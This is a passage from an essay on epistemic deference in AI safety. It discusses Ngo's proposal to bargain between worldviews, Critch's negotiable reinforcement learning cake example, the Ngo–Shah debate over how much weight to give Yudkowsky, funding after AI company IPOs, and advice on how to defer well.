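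Ngo's reply therefore depends on how often important choices are like this one. Decisions about budgets and careers usually have many intermediate options. For a one-off choice with no intermediate options, the policy approach amounts to a weighted vote.

### A bargain made in ignorance

Ngo also objects that a parliament of worldviews inside one person's head can't shift influence between people or between possible worlds. A person's skills may be valuable on one worldview and almost useless on another, and some possible worlds offer far more scope for one worldview's aims. It seems that each worldview should have more influence where it can achieve more, and less elsewhere.

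Ngo imagines the delegates negotiating, before they know which world they will end up in, over decisions by many people in many possible worlds. Each delegate gives up influence over worlds it considers unlikely and people it considers unimportant, in return for more influence elsewhere. A person who weights worldviews today is then trying to reconstruct how much influence such a bargain would have given each worldview in the actual world. Ngo calls the details an open problem and notes a close connection to negotiable reinforcement learning.

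That theory concerns a machine that acts for two people with different values and beliefs. Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, asked which policies are *Pareto optimal*, meaning that no other policy would give one person higher expected utility without giving the other less. Each person's expected utility is calculated from their own beliefs. He proved that every Pareto optimal policy maximises a weighted sum of the two expected utilities. After each observation, the machine must multiply each person's weight by the probability that the person had given to what it observed.

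Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, illustrate this with a cake. Alice is 90% sure the cake will be red, and Bob is 90% sure it will be green. Each values a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. If a robot always splits the cake, each gets 20. If it gives the whole cake to whoever guessed the colour, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, so both prefer the bet, although neither cares about the colour. The robot starts with equal weights on Alice and Bob. When the cake turns out red, it multiplies each weight by the probability that person gave to red. The weights become 0.5 × 0.9 for Alice and 0.5 × 0.1 for Bob, a ratio of nine to one, and the robot gives Alice the whole cake. If each had been only 60% sure, the ratio would be three to two. Giving Alice everything would score 0.6 × 30 = 18, less than the 20 from splitting, so the robot would split the cake.

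So influence does shift toward whichever worldview predicted better, which brings back the predictive accuracy that Ngo wanted to replace with the quality of advice. Accuracy has a narrower role here than in the epistemic approach, because the track record changes how much each worldview controls but not the beliefs within it. A prediction that both sides made with equal confidence changes nothing. But a worldview can lose influence over matters unrelated to its failed prediction, and overconfidence can greatly reduce its influence. If one side assigned a 1% probability to what happened and the other assigned 50%, their relative influence shifts by a factor of fifty. This is hard to reconcile with Ngo's view that overconfidence often does little damage to a worldview's advice.

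The result also makes bargaining and averaging look more alike. A careful averager would maximise a weighted sum of expected values, each calculated within its own worldview. Nash's rule also maximises such a sum, but its weights depend on the options and the disagreement point, whereas an averager fixes them in advance.

Whether one person should accept such a bet depends on how the beliefs and values in her worldviews are related. Suppose she is evenly divided between a worldview on which the cake will probably be red and only Alice's share matters, and one on which it will probably be green and only Bob's share matters. If each worldview is right or wrong as a whole, the bet is worth 27 to her and the split is worth 20. If the colour is independent of whose share matters, the bet is worth only 15, so she should split the cake even though both delegates want to bet. The decision about applying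 to college also depended on whether each worldview is right or wrong as a whole.

### How much must the delegates understand?

Critch assumes that the two people know each other's beliefs, know that they know them, and still disagree. He calls this assumption critical. It leads to the objection that Ngo seems to take most seriously, that people who need to bargain between worldviews lack the understanding they would need to do it well. A person who understood two worldviews well enough to find the best deal between them could perhaps have merged them instead. Delegates who understood each other might also make threats or misstate their priorities to get a better deal.

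Ngo replies that even if they don't reach the best deal, worldviews that cannot understand each other will do better by merging policies than beliefs. People already know how to negotiate, whereas other accounts of modesty have never become intuitive. He expects the method to be useful for simple negotiations over a few decisions, with the delegates acting in good faith.

The trade between A and B supports him. A's delegate needs to know only that B values control of Y more than control of X, not why. Good faith is also easier to arrange among imaginary delegates than among real people, since the person imagining them can rule out threats. But she has to speak for every delegate. If she has misunderstood what Yudkowsky's worldview implies for her own choices, his delegate will bargain for the wrong things, and nobody in the parliament can correct the mistake.

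### Opening the boxes

The alignment researcher John Wentworth commented under the essay that it posed a good problem but that the policy approach was "totally the wrong direction". He thought averaging fails mainly because it treats each worldview as a black box that covers the whole world. In his view, a real worldview consists of a few constraints on how things work and makes no strong predictions about most other matters, so two worldviews seldom conflict. When they do, he recommended examining the constraints to work out when each one holds. He thought Ngo's method treats worldviews even more like black boxes, because it looks only at their recommendations.

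Ngo agreed that opening the box works better when it is possible, and that economics and biology, for example, combine well this way, but he had broader outlooks in mind. An environmentalist may know little about the economy and a neoliberal little about the environment, yet each is confident that the details will prove their own side right. He saw the same pattern in debates about AI, where Yudkowsky often made no strong prediction about any single variable but insisted that no combination of the variables' values would solve the alignment problem.

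Wentworth thought this example helped his case, because Yudkowsky's claim is a simple constraint and more useful than a list of his forecasts. Ngo answered that Paul Christiano, another leading alignment researcher, holds that some combination does solve the problem, so anyone who builds a single worldview from such claims soon reaches a contradiction that is very hard to resolve. He added that the two positions may still lead to almost entirely compatible policies.

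Wentworth was content to leave the contradiction unresolved. If two constraints have each held across a wide range of cases but disagree about alignment, then one of them fails there, and a person who cannot tell which should say so. Forcing a resolution without finding the fault would make her beliefs less accurate. Ngo agreed. He opposed all-things-considered credences as forced resolutions of this kind, and he recommended looking for a policy that fits both Yudkowsky's model and Christiano's. He suspected that his proposal sounded more extreme than it was because he had concentrated on cases where a person can resolve almost nothing. Wentworth allowed that they might be in "violent agreement", though he still thought that the lack of hostility to black boxes was the main problem with deference.

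They still differed about what usually limits people. Wentworth held that a shortage of time need not stop someone from looking inside a worldview, because a few well-chosen constraints can be quick to extract. Ngo took the shortage as given and asked where people should direct their limited effort. Wentworth's method can improve Ngo's here, because a person who extracts one constraint from Yudkowsky's worldview and learns where it has held before can send a better-informed delegate to the parliament.

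## How much influence should a prominent researcher have over other people's decisions and views?

Someone who defers to Yudkowsky or another researcher has to decide how much weight to give that person's worldview in the parliament. Ngo would base the weight on how useful the researcher's advice has been, and he argues that accurate predictions are an unreliable sign of good advice.

### Predictions and advice

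In his essay, Ngo imagines a worldview consisting of the rule "don't believe extreme claims". Anyone who follows the rule will be right far more often than wrong. But the few extreme claims that are true tend to bring the largest opportunities, so missing one or two can outweigh the savings from all the correct dismissals. Suppose a person hears 100 extreme claims, of which 99 are false. Looking into each claim takes 1 unit of effort, and the true one is worth 1,000 units. If she follows the rule, she is right about 99 of the claims and saves 100 units of effort, but she loses the 1,000 units from the true one.

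The example is weaker against someone who predicts in probabilities. If she gives each claim a 1% chance, she is perfectly calibrated and can see that a 1% chance of 1,000 units is worth the effort of looking. Her predictions lead to good advice, provided she also knows what is at stake and what she could do about it.

Ngo's other example is someone who lacks that second kind of knowledge. In the thread under Garfinkel's post, he imagined that the futurist Ray Kurzweil had correctly predicted that computing power would drive AI progress, but had based this on a worldview in which nobody can change the future. This hypothetical Kurzweil has an excellent record but no idea which actions make a difference, so Ngo would give few resources to his recommendations. Rohin Shah replied that a parliament already handles this case, because a delegate who is indifferent between all policies never uses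 his votes. Ngo thought this was fragile. If the delegate came to think one policy was very slightly better than the rest, he would use all his votes to support it, though the other delegates might then get him to back down in exchange for very little.

Conversely, a set of principles can serve people well even if they can't use it to predict which good results will follow.

Ngo concedes that advice is harder to score than predictions. A worldview may have implications for a dozen areas of life, but a person may enter only one of them. She can check the worldview's predictions in all twelve areas but its advice to her only in the one she enters, where she sees a single outcome and can't easily tell good advice from luck. He therefore expects people to keep judging worldviews mostly by their predictions, and asks them to remember that these are a proxy for the quality of the advice. They should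 then care more about whether a prediction was novel and pointed in the right direction, and less about whether the exact probability was right. For example, someone who gives nanotechnology a 50% chance of arriving within a decade and someone who gives it 90% will probably both recommend working on it or on its safety.

Overconfidence about a date can change which plans seem feasible, even when it doesn't change the choice of topic. For example, according to Garfinkel, Yudkowsky's nanotechnology forecast led Yudkowsky's institute to try to build a superintelligence.

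### The exchange between Ngo and Shah

Ngo worked out much of this position while arguing with Shah about how much it matters whether people trust Yudkowsky a lot or a little. He supposed that Yudkowsky's credences in his biggest claims are twice as high as they should be. That error would badly damage Yudkowsky's score as a forecaster, but it should rarely change a decision about a grant in a field like alignment, because estimates of what a grant achieves there are so rough. Another commenter objected that every strategy in nuclear policy might make war more likely, so a factor of two can determine whether a grant helps or harms. Ngo answered that, in alignment at least, altruists should avoid projects where the expected good and harm are that close.

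Shah thought a factor of two was far too small. He had heard second-hand that Yudkowsky put the chance of doom from AI at about 99.99%. At that probability, work to prevent extinction from a pandemic matters in only one possible future in 10,000, because AI kills everyone in the others. Shah's own estimate was below 50%, which makes the same work at least 5,000 times as valuable. He became less sure of the 99.99% figure when he learned that someone else doubted it, but his argument holds for any very high figure.

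Ngo replied that Shah was deferring one question at a time. Yudkowsky also seems to think that money can do little about AI risk, and a funder who borrows his estimate of the danger should borrow that belief too. Ngo then took another of Shah's examples, an organisation devoted to solving Yudkowsky's health problems so that he could do more research. He assumed that its value depends mainly on whether Yudkowsky is right about a few key claims, which Yudkowsky thinks 90% likely and Ngo 10%, and that all other researchers agree with Ngo. A funder who gives Yudkowsky no special trust then puts the chance at about 0.1. If she instead halves his 90% to correct for overconfidence, and gives the result 30% of the weight, she gets

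0.3 × 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.205

Trusting him much more only about doubles the organisation's value.

Shah called this a crazy way to estimate cost-effectiveness. Suppose one person thinks there's a 70% chance that the advocates of deworming are right, and another thinks there's a 50% chance. By Ngo's method, they disagree about the value of deworming by a factor of only 1.4. Shah wanted to compare each project with the alternatives, and he expected good methods to find differences of several orders of magnitude.

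He was right about the calculation. The factor of two depends on assuming that everyone agrees what the organisation would be worth if Yudkowsky were right. If a project is instead worth 1,000 units on Yudkowsky's worldview and 1 unit on everyone else's, raising the weight on his worldview from 1% to 30% raises the average from about 11 to about 301, a factor of 27.

Ngo answered that he wanted to combine policies, without any averaging. Shah restated the idea as choosing a panel of people, giving each a weight, and dividing resources among their recommended policies in proportion to those weights. He found this reasonable and agreed that most of his calculations did not apply to it. But the weights now served the purpose that credences had served before, and cutting someone's weight from 0.5 to 0.3 would move a fifth of all resources.

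So they discussed how to set the weights. Both gave informal scores out of ten for how closely each kind of evidence correlates with a person's future impact, and Shah also scored how easy each kind is to judge.

| Evidence about the person | Ease of judging (Shah) | Link to future impact (Shah) | Link to future impact (Ngo) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated beliefs and credences | 5 | 3 | 2 for calibration, 3 for being right about the direction |
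| Coherence of the worldview | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| How well past advice would have worked | 1 | 7 | no score |

These numbers are guesses, and neither Ngo nor Shah said how to measure them, so their reasons are more useful. Ngo rated coherence highly because he thought the largest achievements often require a strong, coherent view. Shah thought that almost anyone people consider deferring to is already coherent, so coherence does little to distinguish experts.

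Ngo also thought past advice was not that hard to judge, at least for Yudkowsky, who got people to start technical alignment work much earlier. Shah agreed that this was probably good overall, but asked how many people would have worked on alignment without Yudkowsky, and whether Yudkowsky's forceful rhetoric had steered them towards the wrong problems. Several machine learning researchers had told Shah they were put off by "that crazy stuff from Yudkowsky".

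By the end, Ngo and Shah agreed that deference matters more to people who have to make decisions now than to researchers, and that being right about the direction matters more than calibration. They still disagreed about how much decisions depend on the weight given to each worldview. Ngo expected a large change in Yudkowsky's weight to look small from the standpoint of other worldviews, because Yudkowsky's delegate would give up influence over most decisions in exchange for the few that matter most to Yudkowsky. Shah replied that every worldview needs money and time. Bargaining stops the delegates from working against each other but doesn't create more of either resource, so raising a worldview's weight from 10% to 20% still redirects a tenth of the total.

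Both are partly right. If value grows with the square root of spending, moving a worldview from 10% to 20% of a budget increases what it achieves by 41%, while the worldview with the other 90% achieves about 6% less. Separate decisions can be even less sensitive to a worldview's weight. In the earlier trade over decisions X and Y, Nash's rule gives the same bargain whether worldview B has a weight of 0.4 or 0.5.

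### Funders, organisers and researchers

Ngo had another reason to think the weights mattered little to funders. He told Shah in 2022 that doubling a worldview's share would change little in AI alignment, because nobody knew how to use more money. That is a poor guide now. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reported that the AI safety group Redwood Research runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving, the new name of Open Philanthropy. Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, expected AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI went public.

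Anthropic went public in November 2026. According to KQED's *Anthropic's Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*, the company has pledged 5% of its shares, and its seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their equity. Much of this money may go to causes other than AI safety, and some of it may never arrive. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asks how exposed the field's funders are to a crash in the value of AI companies. It is also unclear how much good an additional dollar would do. But when a funder has this much money to divide, it matters whether a worldview gets 10% or 20%.

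Some donors already divide money roughly as Ngo suggests. Lightcone Commons, a grantmaking platform, lets them delegate their giving to evaluators of their choice, after a simulation of where the money would go. Donors can look through records of past evaluations when deciding whom to trust, so they can judge an evaluator's advice without knowing that person's probability of doom. Advice is still hard to score, though, and Lightcone Commons warns that there are very few reliable signs of a good grant.

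An organiser who introduces newcomers to the field has a different kind of influence. Shah imagined one who tosses a weighted coin to decide whether a newcomer starts with Yudkowsky's approach or another. Raising the chance of Yudkowsky's approach from 10% to 20% doubles the number of people who start with it, and many of them will later act on what they learned. Shah guessed that Yudkowsky would give a typical set of alignment papers less than a 1% chance of helping someone become an effective researcher, while Shah would give it more than 50%.

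Training programmes make the same sort of choice when they decide which projects to offer. In December 2026, Garg collected the projects of MATS and three similar programmes for *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships*, and described each project as a bet. A newcomer who joins one of these projects may adopt a senior researcher's view of what matters without deciding to defer to anyone.

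Ngo thinks researchers should defer least when choosing their own research agenda. He argues that, over a career, it is better to develop one worldview you understand very well, because half-understood pieces of other people's worldviews will give you conflicting guidance. Your own worldview also usually gives you the most usable advice, and developing it gives other people a wider range of worldviews to draw on.

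Former MIRI researcher Tsvi Benson-Tilsen explains in *Dangers of deference* (2022) that a researcher who defers gets an opinion without the detail that produced it, so she can't use it to guide her work or revise it correctly when evidence arrives. She also has less reason to look for evidence, since she is going to defer anyway. One commenter suggested that people exploring a field should defer about what is worth investigating and then investigate it using their own judgement. Ngo had given readers of Yudkowsky nearly the same advice.

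### Circular deference

Deference can also mislead people who never chose to defer. Suppose that, in the weather example, four neighbours repeat the farmer's 80% without saying where they got it, while the walker keeps to her own 20%. A visitor who averages all six people's answers gets 70%, although the two people who looked at the sky average 50%. If the farmer then hears that most of the village expects rain, he may become more confident, and his neighbours may follow him, even though nobody has looked at the sky again. Ngo worries about cycles like this among people who exchange all-things-considered credences, and he hopes the policy approach will encourage them to talk about their own worldviews.

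It is hard to say how common this is in AI safety. For *Deference on AI timelines*, Clarke and McCaffary (2023) asked 91 users of two discussion sites, the Effective Altruism Forum and LessWrong, whom they deferred to most on when advanced AI would arrive. Respondents most often named themselves and Ajeya Cotra, who had written a long report on the question at Open Philanthropy. Both answers came up at least twice as often as any other. Yudkowsky, who founded LessWrong, was in the next group, with Paul Christiano, Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy and the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo.

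The survey gives little support to the idea that Yudkowsky dominated opinion. But it took place four months after Garfinkel's post and asked about AI timelines, while Garfinkel was worried about estimates of risk. Clarke and McCaffary also grouped Cotra, Karnofsky and Christiano together because their views rest on similar assumptions, so the three may provide much less than three independent opinions. Respondents volunteered, and they may have liked to say that they think for themselves. One reader of the results admitted that even when she seemed to have her own view, Cotra's and Kokotajlo's timelines had largely shaped it.

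### Did people defer too much to Yudkowsky?

In *The problem of graceful deference*, Benson-Tilsen (2025) says he thinks that shared deference led the whole field to make the same mistake. He calls Yudkowsky the best strategic thinker on existential risk from AI, but believes that he and others who followed Yudkowsky put too much effort into technical research and too little into "social victory", meaning convincing everyone not to build the technology. When people asked him in 2016 why he worked on decision theory, the study of rational choice, he would explain how it might help with controlling AI. He now wishes he had said that he was mainly following Yudkowsky, and that he found the subject interesting and knew some mathematics.

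His remedy is for people to say when they are deferring and to whom. Listeners can then examine Yudkowsky's reasons instead of arguing with what looks like a consensus. Clarke's *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to* (2022) had already suggested wording for this, including an admission that the speaker has no independent view and doesn't know whom to trust.

Wei Dai, who has long written about AI risk on LessWrong, doubted that this went far enough. He listed strategic errors that he thought were obvious at the time and had criticised then. For example, Yudkowsky had believed that a small team could win a race to build AI while also working out how to make it safe. Dai also blamed Yudkowsky for writing so confidently and not discouraging deference. He argued that anyone planning to spend a career on AI risk could have studied these questions first and formed their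 own judgement.

Benson-Tilsen answered that each question was hard enough to take up a career, and that a newcomer couldn't master them all before starting. He added that he had told dozens of newcomers to defer less. Dai then suggested that Yudkowsky was good at explaining the background to strategic questions but less good at choosing a strategy, and that people had trusted his strategic choices too much. Garfinkel had made a similar distinction between Yudkowsky's originality and his credences.

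Neither of them shows that a less deferential field would have put more effort into persuasion, or that persuasion would have worked. But Dai has found a gap in the remedy of naming one's sources. If everyone in 2016 had named Yudkowsky as their source, an observer would have known that there was one opinion rather than fifty, but somebody would still have had to check whether it was right.

### When to defer, and how to form a view

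The case for deferring starts from the fact that people have limited time. Owen Cotton-Barratt, Greaves's co-author on bargaining, argued in 2022 that for most questions you can find someone whose judgement would be better than yours if they knew the facts you know. In his view, you should defer to that person if you only want an accurate answer and they are easy enough to find. He recommends deferring on subjects you don't hope to master, and early in learning a field that has agreed measures of progress. He is less sure about fields without such measures, which arguably include AI alignment.

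Cotton-Barratt also warns about deferring to what you imagine an expert would say, based on an article you once read. A person who invents a delegate for Yudkowsky is doing this. The policy approach therefore works better if she can ask him, or someone who knows his views well, what he would recommend to a person in her position.

Ngo distinguishes deferring to someone's judgement from deferring to their authority. A junior researcher can carry out a supervisor's plan because that is her job, and still tell the supervisor that she thinks another plan is better. This lets her contribute to a large project without having to believe its assumptions.

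Choosing which expert to defer to also takes judgement. One writer on the Effective Altruism Forum had considered, half jokingly, assigning a forecaster to each face of a die, rolling it, and planning a career around that forecaster's timeline. The writer later decided that thinking about whom to trust had been a way to avoid learning the arguments. People need some knowledge of the subject even to decide whether a good forecasting record should count for more than inside knowledge of an AI company.

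Benson-Tilsen's *Tools for deferring gracefully* (2025) has practical suggestions for getting started. You are probably deferring if you can't recall the arguments for a belief or say what would change your mind. If you adjust your probability towards other people's, Benson-Tilsen suggests also reporting the unadjusted figure. If you can't judge a claim, you can still say what would make you stop trusting the person you got it from, such as visible errors in the part of their case that you can follow. Often a weaker claim that you can check is enough to settle what to do, so you can avoid the hard question.

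He also asks people to respect how much work it takes to doubt something important. In years of mentoring newcomers, he watched them ask established researchers at workshops what to work on, and he never found a way to make them see that they were "downloading a consensus". He suggests picking one question each month or year and starting the long process of becoming an expert on it, while deferring on the rest for now.
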